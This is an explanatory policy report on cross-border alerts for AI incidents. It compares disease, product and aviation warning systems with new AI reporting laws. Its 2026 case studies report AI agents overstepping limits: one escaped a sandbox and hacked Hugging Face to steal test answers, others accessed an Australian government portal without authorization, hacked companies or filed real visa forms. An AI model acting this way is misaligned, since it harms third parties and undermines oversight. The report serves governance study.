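# Cross-Border Alerts for Dangerous AI Capabilities and Failures: What Disease, Product and Aviation Warning Systems Show

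## What is a cross-border alert, and how do the three older systems work?

A cross-border alert is a warning that one country, or an international body, sends to other countries about a danger that could reach them. Governments have exchanged warnings about epidemics for more than a century, and about aircraft and consumer goods for several decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) creates a similar need. Companies in a few countries develop the most capable AI models, and people almost everywhere use them, so a fault found in California may matter the same day to a hospital in Kenya or a power grid in Poland.

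Some governments now require AI companies to tell them when something goes wrong. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted four jurisdictions that had such laws for general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The authority that receives a report may or may not pass it on to other governments. Three older systems offer decades of experience with sharing warnings across borders. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), countries notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of health events that may cross borders. Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX, is the European Union's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. Airworthiness directives are legally binding orders to inspect, repair or restrict aircraft of a given type.

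### Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorization. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would enable serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has used the capability.

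The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has its own definitions of AI incidents and hazards, which took experts and officials more than 18 months to agree, according to OECD's *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) mainly distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. An "AI incident" is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. In an "AI hazard", the same harms have not happened but "could plausibly" follow. Near misses count as hazards.

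The OECD's definition of "incident" therefore requires harm. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gets out of its test environment and reads files it had no permission to open, without harming anyone. Under the OECD's scheme, this is probably only a hazard. Under the definition at the start of this passage, it is an incident, because control over the system has already failed and the absence of damage may have been luck.

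Wei and Heim also use the terms differently. Their "incident" includes both near misses and "harm events", while "hazard" means the condition of a system that comes before either. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Two regulators who both promise to share "incidents" may therefore have quite different events in mind, which is tolerable in a research database but much worse in an alarm system.

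Dangerous capabilities are hard to classify because a capability is not an event and has no date, place or victim. The OECD's wording covers capabilities through the term "circumstance", and through a note by Perset and Aranda that AI-related risks are hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents. In *Message Incoming*, which proposes a voluntary reporting hub for the United States, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) likewise take the OECD's definitions to cover capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their opening example is a laboratory that finds a novel dangerous capability in its own model.

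That reading has good precedents, because all three older systems allow alerts before anyone is hurt. An "event" under the IHR can be "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". Product authorities send notices about toys that failed a laboratory test, and aviation authorities issue directives over cracks that mechanics found on the ground.

The OECD also grades incidents by severity. A "serious" incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a "disaster" may exceed a community's capacity to cope. But Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious, so two governments can disagree about whether the same failure meets the trigger, the condition that makes a warning due.

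### From detection to action

A report is what a company tells a public authority. An alert is what a country, or an international body, tells other countries. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems aim either at learning from failures or at holding companies to account, and rarely manage both. An alert has a more immediate purpose, which is to reach people who are exposed while they can still do something about it. Any system that does this needs five steps:

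1. Someone detects the problem. It may be the developer, but it may equally be a customer, an outside researcher or a victim.
2. The company reports it to a public authority.
3. The home state, the country with legal authority over the company, assesses the report. It has to judge whether the problem is real, how bad it is and who else is exposed.
4. The home state, or an international body, alerts the receiving states, whose people or systems are exposed.
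5. The receiving states act. They take or order corrective action, a step that removes or reduces the danger, such as a fix, a restriction or a withdrawal, or they warn those who can.

Between the fourth and fifth steps, each country needs a contact point, an office that sends and receives alerts at any hour.

An alert fails if any one step fails, and existing work on AI covers the early steps much better than the late ones. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers a common form for the second step, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, but expressly gives no guidance on corrective action. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from reputable news outlets, helps with detection and research, but no government has to read it.

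The first link also involves more people and organizations than it might seem. Wei and Heim compare AI incidents to pesticide harms, knowledge of which is scattered among farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and several government agencies. They expect knowledge of AI incidents to be just as dispersed, so a system that takes reports only from developers would miss much of it.

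### Disease: the International Health Regulations

The IHR bind 196 countries, according to WHO's overview page *International Health Regulations*, and Palestine joined in December 2025. The current text, with amendments that took effect in September 2025, applies to only 182 of the 196. The United States is the most important doubtful case. Its government announced in January 2026 that its withdrawal from WHO was complete, and the administration has stated that the country will no longer be bound by the Regulations, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. But the United States formally rejected only the latest amendments, so its legal position is unclear. This matters for AI because several of the leading developers are American.

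Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), countries send and receive health alerts through WHO. Each country designates a National IHR Focal Point, which WHO can reach at any time, and WHO keeps matching offices. Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a country must assess health events on its territory and notify WHO of any that may amount to an international emergency. WHO may also use reports from other sources, but before acting on them it must ask the country concerned to verify them. It then sends other countries, in confidence, the information they need to respond. WHO may not make a country's notification generally available to other countries until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. The chain includes no companies, and clinics, laboratories and local health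 services do the work that falls to the developer in AI.

The strongest alert is a declaration by WHO's Director-General of a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one on May 17, 2026 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. A committee of outside experts normally meets first, but in remarks that WHO (2026) published on May 20, Tedros said he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening it. The committee met on May 19 and agreed with the declaration.

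With the declaration, WHO advised the affected countries to screen departing travelers, their neighbors to get laboratories and response teams ready, and all other countries to keep their borders open. WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in November, after a meeting of the committee. Countries have a legal duty to tell WHO about an outbreak, but not to follow these recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice".

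### Consumer products: Safety Gate and GlobalRecalls

Safety Gate has far fewer members, just the 27 countries of the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It now operates under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024. The system covers toys, electrical goods, cosmetics, cars and most other consumer products, but not food or medicines, which have their own alert systems.

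When a national authority acts against a product that poses a serious risk, or a company does so voluntarily, the authority enters a notification through its national contact point, describing the product, the risk and the measures taken. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, checks the notification and circulates it to the other members, whose authorities look for the product on their own markets and record what they found and did. The Commission also publishes a version for consumers. Companies have a separate online channel for telling authorities about dangerous products and accidents, which is a nearly exact example of the second link of the chain.

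The duties to notify and to follow up are legally binding, but a notification does not order a recall in any other country. Each authority decides how to handle the product in its own territory, although the Commission can impose EU-wide measures in some serious cases. Members share a market and a legal system but still act separately, which works partly because a common regulation defines "dangerous" for all of them. An AI alert system linking countries with different laws would lack that shared definition.

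GlobalRecalls, a portal that the OECD opened in 2012, extends beyond Europe and requires much less of its participants. Perset and colleagues write that it collects information on mandatory and voluntary recalls issued by government authorities. Anyone can search it. A regulator in Brazil can find out that Australia has recalled a heater, but nobody has to notify Brazil, and Brazil has no duty to check. The portal has already had some influence on AI policy, as one of the four models from which Perset and colleagues drew the criteria for their AI reporting form.

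### Aircraft: from State of Design to State of Registry

Aviation has the tightest arrangement. It rests on the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which has 193 parties. Annex 8, which covers airworthiness, divides the work between two countries. The State of Design is responsible for the design of an aircraft type. For a Boeing airliner, that is the United States, acting through its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For an Airbus, the EU's aviation safety agency does the job on behalf of the member states. The State of Registry is the country where the individual aircraft is registered, so a Boeing flown by Ethiopian Airlines will normally have Ethiopia as its State of Registry.

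When a country first registers an aircraft of a given type, it informs the State of Design. From then on, the State of Design must send it the information needed to keep that type safe to fly, usually as airworthiness directives. The sender therefore has a list of recipients before anything goes wrong. The registering country, called the State of Registry, must make sure that reports of faults and defects reach the organization responsible for the design. It must also send the State of Design any mandatory instructions it has issued itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets these rules in Annex 8 but does not relay the messages.

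An FAA directive is law for aircraft on the American register but has no legal force abroad. Annex 8 requires the State of Registry either to adopt the information in a directive directly or to assess it and take appropriate action. Many countries automatically adopt directives from the State of Design. An FAA directive can therefore ground aircraft in dozens of countries, but only because each country has chosen to give it that effect.

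### How far the likeness to AI goes

Many other warning systems exist. Wei and Heim drew on nine industries, including nuclear power, dams and railways, but they focused on reporting within the United States. The IHR, the product systems and airworthiness directives all cross borders, and they deal with different kinds of danger. A disease spreads by itself, and nobody is in charge of it. An unsafe product is already in people's homes. A design defect is in every aircraft of the type, wherever it flies. A failure of an AI model can resemble any of these, depending largely on how the model reached its users.

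Disease is the closest comparison for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation, so the warning has to go everywhere the copies went. WHO could sort countries by their distance from the Ebola outbreak, but distance does not indicate risk for a model that becomes available everywhere at once. The countries most at risk may be those that have built it into their hospitals and banks, or those whose software it is good at attacking.

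Copies of a model version are also identical, so a flaw in one is present in all the others from the start. An Ebola case in Bunia, by contrast, does not imply one in Lisbon. This difference strengthens the argument for an early alert, because every other country can learn something about its own copies from a single well-documented failure.

Product alerts fit the many cases in which an AI model is built into another product, such as a tutoring app or a customer service line, and the user doesn't know who made the model. As with a faulty battery, the warning has to pass from the maker through other firms to the user. But unlike a battery maker, a company that hosts its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once after sale, sometimes under the same name, so an alert may describe a version that no longer exists by the time anyone reads it.

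Instant updates are mostly good, but they change the order of events. In the older systems, the warning goes out first, and then somebody in the receiving state pulls the product or repairs the aircraft. With a hosted model, the repair may be complete before any foreign government has heard of the problem. Croxton and colleagues ask whether a laboratory that found a dangerous flaw would tell the world, notify its government in confidence or patch it quietly. Quiet patching removes the danger for the future, which makes it tempting, but it doesn't help a bank that needs to know what the faulty version did to its accounts last week, or anyone still running an older copy.

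Aviation looks like the best fit for the leading hosted models, because a few designers in a few home states supply many countries that depend on a design they did not approve. But AI lacks two things that make the aviation system work. The first is a register. Ethiopia's authorities know which aircraft are on theirs, while few governments could list the places where a given AI model is in use. The second is an agreed definition of normal use. Authorities certify an aircraft for stated conditions, and a defect is a departure from that standard. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and its behavior varies with the instructions, tools and permissions that people give it. Wei and Heim note that harms can arise in very different settings and that new capabilities may appear after release. A home state might test a model, find nothing wrong and miss a failure that appears only in a language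 or industry it did not test.

One company may also serve every country, so a failure to warn could do more harm than in the older systems. In an epidemic, many governments see cases of their own, and under the IHR they should also tell WHO about risks they identify outside their territory. With a hosted model, a single company under a single government may hold the best evidence, the records of what the system did. That company could write to all its customers in an afternoon, and for some faults a letter would be enough. But a letter would not reach people who are exposed without being customers, such as the operators of a water plant that somebody is using the model to attack. Those operators would depend on the company's home state to warn their government.

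## What must AI companies report today, and how did reporting work in 2026?

Few laws require AI companies to report incidents, and those that do are new. For general-purpose AI, Wei and Heim counted only two such laws in July 2025 and four by November, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The first real cases came in 2026, when AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acted on outside computer systems in ways nobody had asked for. The companies made some of the resulting disclosures voluntarily and several late, and it is doubtful that the laws required even the most serious of them.

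### The duties on the books

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply.

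Both articles use the term "serious incident", which the Act defines by its results. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quoted the list: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm added that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A company therefore has to decide for itself, usually in the middle of a crisis, how bad damage to property must be to count as "serious".

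Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Companies can sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. The code sets fixed deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

In the United States, state laws impose the reporting duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all combine transparency rules, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents", which the other two laws define in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four kinds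 of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer, under several further conditions.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
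| EU code of practice (voluntary, July 2025) | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (August 2026 in the original Act) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the EU country where the incident happened |
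| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State |
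| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State of Illinois |
| China, interim measures on generative AI (since August 2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Illegal content | No fixed period | The competent authorities |
| China, measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (since November 2025) | Network operators, which can include AI companies | Cybersecurity incidents above a set grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace regulators, sector authorities or police, depending on the operator |
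| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Operators of AI systems above a computing threshold | Results of risk assessment and incident management | No fixed period for a single incident | Ministry of Science and ICT |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce it only a year later. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives August 2026 as the start of Article 73. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 depends on those rules, so postponing them leaves it with little to apply to in the meantime.

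When Article 73 does apply, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software teams. It may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later. This is sensible for an alarm system, since the facts that matter most to other people are usually available well before the full explanation.

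The EU has the heaviest penalties for failing to report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also tried to make reporting less intimidating. When it published its form for Article 55 reports, it made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

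The Asian rules are harder to compare. China's deadlines are by far the shortest in the table, but they come from a law on computer networks, and its generative AI rules mostly concern what a chatbot writes. South Korea's law requires operators of very large systems to manage safety incidents and submit the results of their safety measures to the government, but it sets no deadline for reporting each incident.

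### Which duties reach a foreign government

Every duty in the table requires a company to report to a public authority. That authority may be foreign, because the EU's law applies to companies that operate in its market, whatever their nationality. OpenAI is American, but it offers its models in the EU, so it has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

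Only Article 73 requires news of an incident to pass from one government to another. A national authority that receives a report must immediately notify the Commission through the rapid exchange procedure for dangerous products, which underlies Safety Gate. If an AI system in a Portuguese water plant failed badly, the news could reach Finland by the same route as a warning about a dangerous household appliance. That route serves EU members and a few close partners.

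Reports under Article 55 have no such relay. Article 78(5) lets the AI Office share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement with the Commission and EU members. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should make such an agreement, because the AI Office will soon hold information relevant to American security. But such agreements are voluntary and would not oblige anyone to send a warning.

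American state laws focus on domestic reporting. Under SB 53, California's officials may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. Some state laws set tighter limits on what a state may share from companies' assessments of models in internal use, which are probably the best source of early warnings. Arnold and Llerena find these limits "confusing".

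*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. Under SB 53 so far, a country can be exposed to a Californian model but have no right to be told about its failures. Australia was in that position in 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had trouble finding the figures. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

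The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned them into a timeline. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and OpenAI's critics have usually given the date as June 18, the date in California at the time.

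OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident for almost eight weeks. After the Hugging Face breach in July, described below, it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age quotes it, and its security team had documented the incident by August 12. It then waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which compares OpenAI's account with press reports, the company said it wanted to finish its investigation so that it could send the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

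OpenAI eventually reported the incident in a five-paragraph email about a "security vulnerability". It sent the email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, run by Services Australia, the agency behind the portal. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It did not write to the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator or the country's AI Safety Institute. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the incident.

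Nobody at Services Australia saw the email that day. The agency's cybersecurity team found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox, according to the documents. On Monday, the team began checking whether the weakness was real, and the agency's head of information security gave other technology executives a first warning. On Tuesday, September 15, testers confirmed the weakness, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the country's cyber defense.

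Information Age found that the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email, which would be about September 19. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. By then government staff were worrying in their messages that the company might announce the breach before they were ready. On September 24 Albanese publicly rebuked OpenAI for taking too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

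The first report was also thin, and later statements contradicted it on one point. In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In its public account at the end of September, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. The company may have learned more in between. But a security team needs to know about stolen credentials quickly so that they can be replaced, and anyone who relied on the email would have seen no need to do so.

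Other agencies besides Services Australia were involved. OpenAI says that it also told Victoria's health department on September 10, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on September 18, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24. It says it told the Institute last because the statistics its agents had obtained there seemed to be public, so the activity did not meet the company's thresholds for disclosure. OpenAI has not published those thresholds. By its own account, its agents had also tried and failed to get around the Institute's access controls. Those attempts were at least near misses, and the Institute might have wanted to know about them before the prime minister appeared on television.

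There is some doubt about how serious the Medicare breach was. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and found that it had allowed guests to send queries since an upgrade in 2025, so at least some of what the agent did may have been open to any visitor. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack at all. The Record published its analysis before OpenAI gave its fuller account, and did not address the claims that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

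The doubt makes only a limited difference for the reporting system, because OpenAI had concluded by August 12 that its agent had done something it was not supposed to do on a foreign government's server. Services Australia could have checked the rest within days, as it later did.

OpenAI apologized on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization and that it "should have handled our response better". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, conceded to Australian lawmakers on October 6 that the company had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

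The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But it also found that the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks, were not designed to recognize an incident like this one. OpenAI's email went to the wrong place, and the people who received it had no reason to pass it to more senior officials. Officials were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so they first treated it as an ordinary technical weakness, and nobody considered the wider implications early on.

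Australia still has no reporting duty that would have changed this. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10, and the third is to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no obligation and sets no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and legislation is due in 2027.

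### Hugging Face, and a report that may not have been due

The incident that prompted OpenAI to review its records had happened in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards switched off, in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, to get the test's answers.

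Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm on July 16, when it announced that it had detected a significant breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It later published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. OpenAI's response was fairly open by the standards of 2026, and it was largely voluntary.

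OpenAI is based in California, where the law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm and do not apply here, because nobody died and the financial damage was limited. The fourth has three conditions, which Arnold and Llerena examine in turn. The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior. And the episode must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

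They think the first condition is arguable, because the agents tried to pass a test with stolen answers but may have just used every means available and hidden nothing. The second is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, but this breach was far from causing mass injury. All three conditions must hold, so they conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

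Their deeper complaint is that the law makes a company determine whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, before it has to report anything. A company often cannot tell until somebody has investigated, and a report is meant to start that investigation. Even a mandatory report, under the current state laws, needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) wrote in September that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) judged in November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the bar for reporting in California, New York or Illinois. New York and Illinois have cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but it applies only to incidents that meet the bar.

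In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

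In Europe, OpenAI reported the same incident to the AI Office. By mid-October the Office had judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

In July, Arnold and Llerena collected questions, some from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, that a regulator might still want answered after a first disclosure. They include how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had been given, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and then to stop it, whether anything similar had happened before, and how soon the company alerted those affected. Without answers, an official cannot tell whether to treat the episode as one laboratory's careless setup or as a warning about every similarly capable model.

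Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI was obliged to report the breach to the AI Office. The breach caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) disagree with Fischer and Presta in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holding that this incident was reportable, though future ones may not be.

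The disagreement seems to be about whether the list of harms covers a break-in. The duty to report applied if compromised servers count as serious harm to property, or if the Commission's reading prevails. If a court reads the list strictly, the duty did not apply, and OpenAI is under investigation over a report it never had to make. OpenAI's position is weaker than a non-signatory's would be, because it signed a code of practice with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the code is voluntary, and signing it does not amount to a legal duty.

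### Gemini, the visa forms and Mythos

Google's case had the weakest disclosure. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and, Fischer and Presta write, did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Anthropic's case was milder, and Anthropic reported it without being asked. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions at the same time, including a false tip that a model had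 sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

Reporting laws handle dangerous capabilities, such as those of Claude Mythos Preview, even less well than incidents like these, which have a date and a place. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but restricted access to it because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

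This news mattered to other governments because other companies would probably have such a model within the year, and every country's hospitals, banks and ministries run flawed software. Yet no incident-reporting duty in the table applied, since nothing had gone wrong. The EU comes closest to requiring companies to report capabilities. Its code of practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a safety report on a new model by the time they place it on the EU market, but it is debatable whether a release to a few chosen partners counts.

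The US government did get involved, and Arnold and Llerena cite the response to Mythos as an example of it taking the lead once a model raises national security concerns. Beyond the United States, warnings were discretionary. Anthropic chose the organizations in Project Glasswing, and it and the US government could choose which foreign governments to brief, and in what order. None of the laws would have put those briefings on record. A government that wasn't briefed had no office to ask and no way to find out whether its neighbors had been warned weeks earlier. In an epidemic, by contrast, every country has a focal point that WHO can contact.

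### Washington asks for immediate disclosure

On September 29, the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. In early October, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hoefer, the task force said after Anthropic's disclosures that companies must reveal any incident with their models at once and repair the damage without delay.

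Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Still, a company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel nearly as obliged to report them as if the law required it.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, Hoefer reports, three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The three were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

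The guidance contains a better definition than any of the laws. A "super intelligence control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has placed on the task, or the means of human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and there is no need to prove deception, count injuries or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. On the public facts, the Hugging Face case would easily qualify. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the definition, and the Medicare case probably does too, if the agent did what OpenAI says it did.

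The definition excludes cases in which an outsider is the main cause, such as someone tricking a model into misbehaving. The task force's wider remit covers those cases, along with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The agencies define near misses separately, as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and have set up channels for companies to share both incidents and near misses. They also want companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before switching a system back on. A company that took these steps would have had good answers to most of the questions about Hugging Face.

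It would have helped Australia less. The channels send reports to three American agencies, one of them an intelligence service, and the new process sends them to the Pentagon. If these had existed in August, OpenAI might have told the US government about the Medicare portal within a day of finding the problem, but US officials would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

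## What should trigger an alert?

A trigger is the rule an official uses to decide whether other countries need to hear about a company's report. The official often has to decide quickly and with little evidence. A narrow trigger leaves out real dangers, and a broad one can produce so many warnings that people stop reading them. The older warning systems for disease, products and aviation use a fixed list, a set of questions that call for judgment, a calculation of risk, or some mixture of these.

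### The IHR's list and its four questions

The previous version of the IHR covered just three diseases. When governments extended the rules to any event that might become an international emergency, they needed a way to recognize such events, as Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Global Public Health Security*. Annex 2 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* provides a one-page flowchart for this purpose.

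The official first checks a list of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Even a single case of any of these must always be reported to WHO. A longer list includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. These diseases don't automatically require a notification, but the official must always use four questions to assess them, as well as any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. Amendments from 2024 specifically mention clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, presumably because of Covid-19.

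1. Is the public health impact serious? The answer is yes if there are many cases or deaths for that place and time, if the event could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? Examples are an unknown agent, or a disease that the country had eliminated.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? Even inquiries from foreign officials or journalists count towards a yes.

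Any two yes answers require a notification. With fewer, the official waits and reassesses when more information arrives. An event can therefore qualify without being serious, if it is unusual and likely to spread to other countries. An event can also count as serious because of its potential impact. WHO's examples of high impact include a significant risk with few or no human cases so far.

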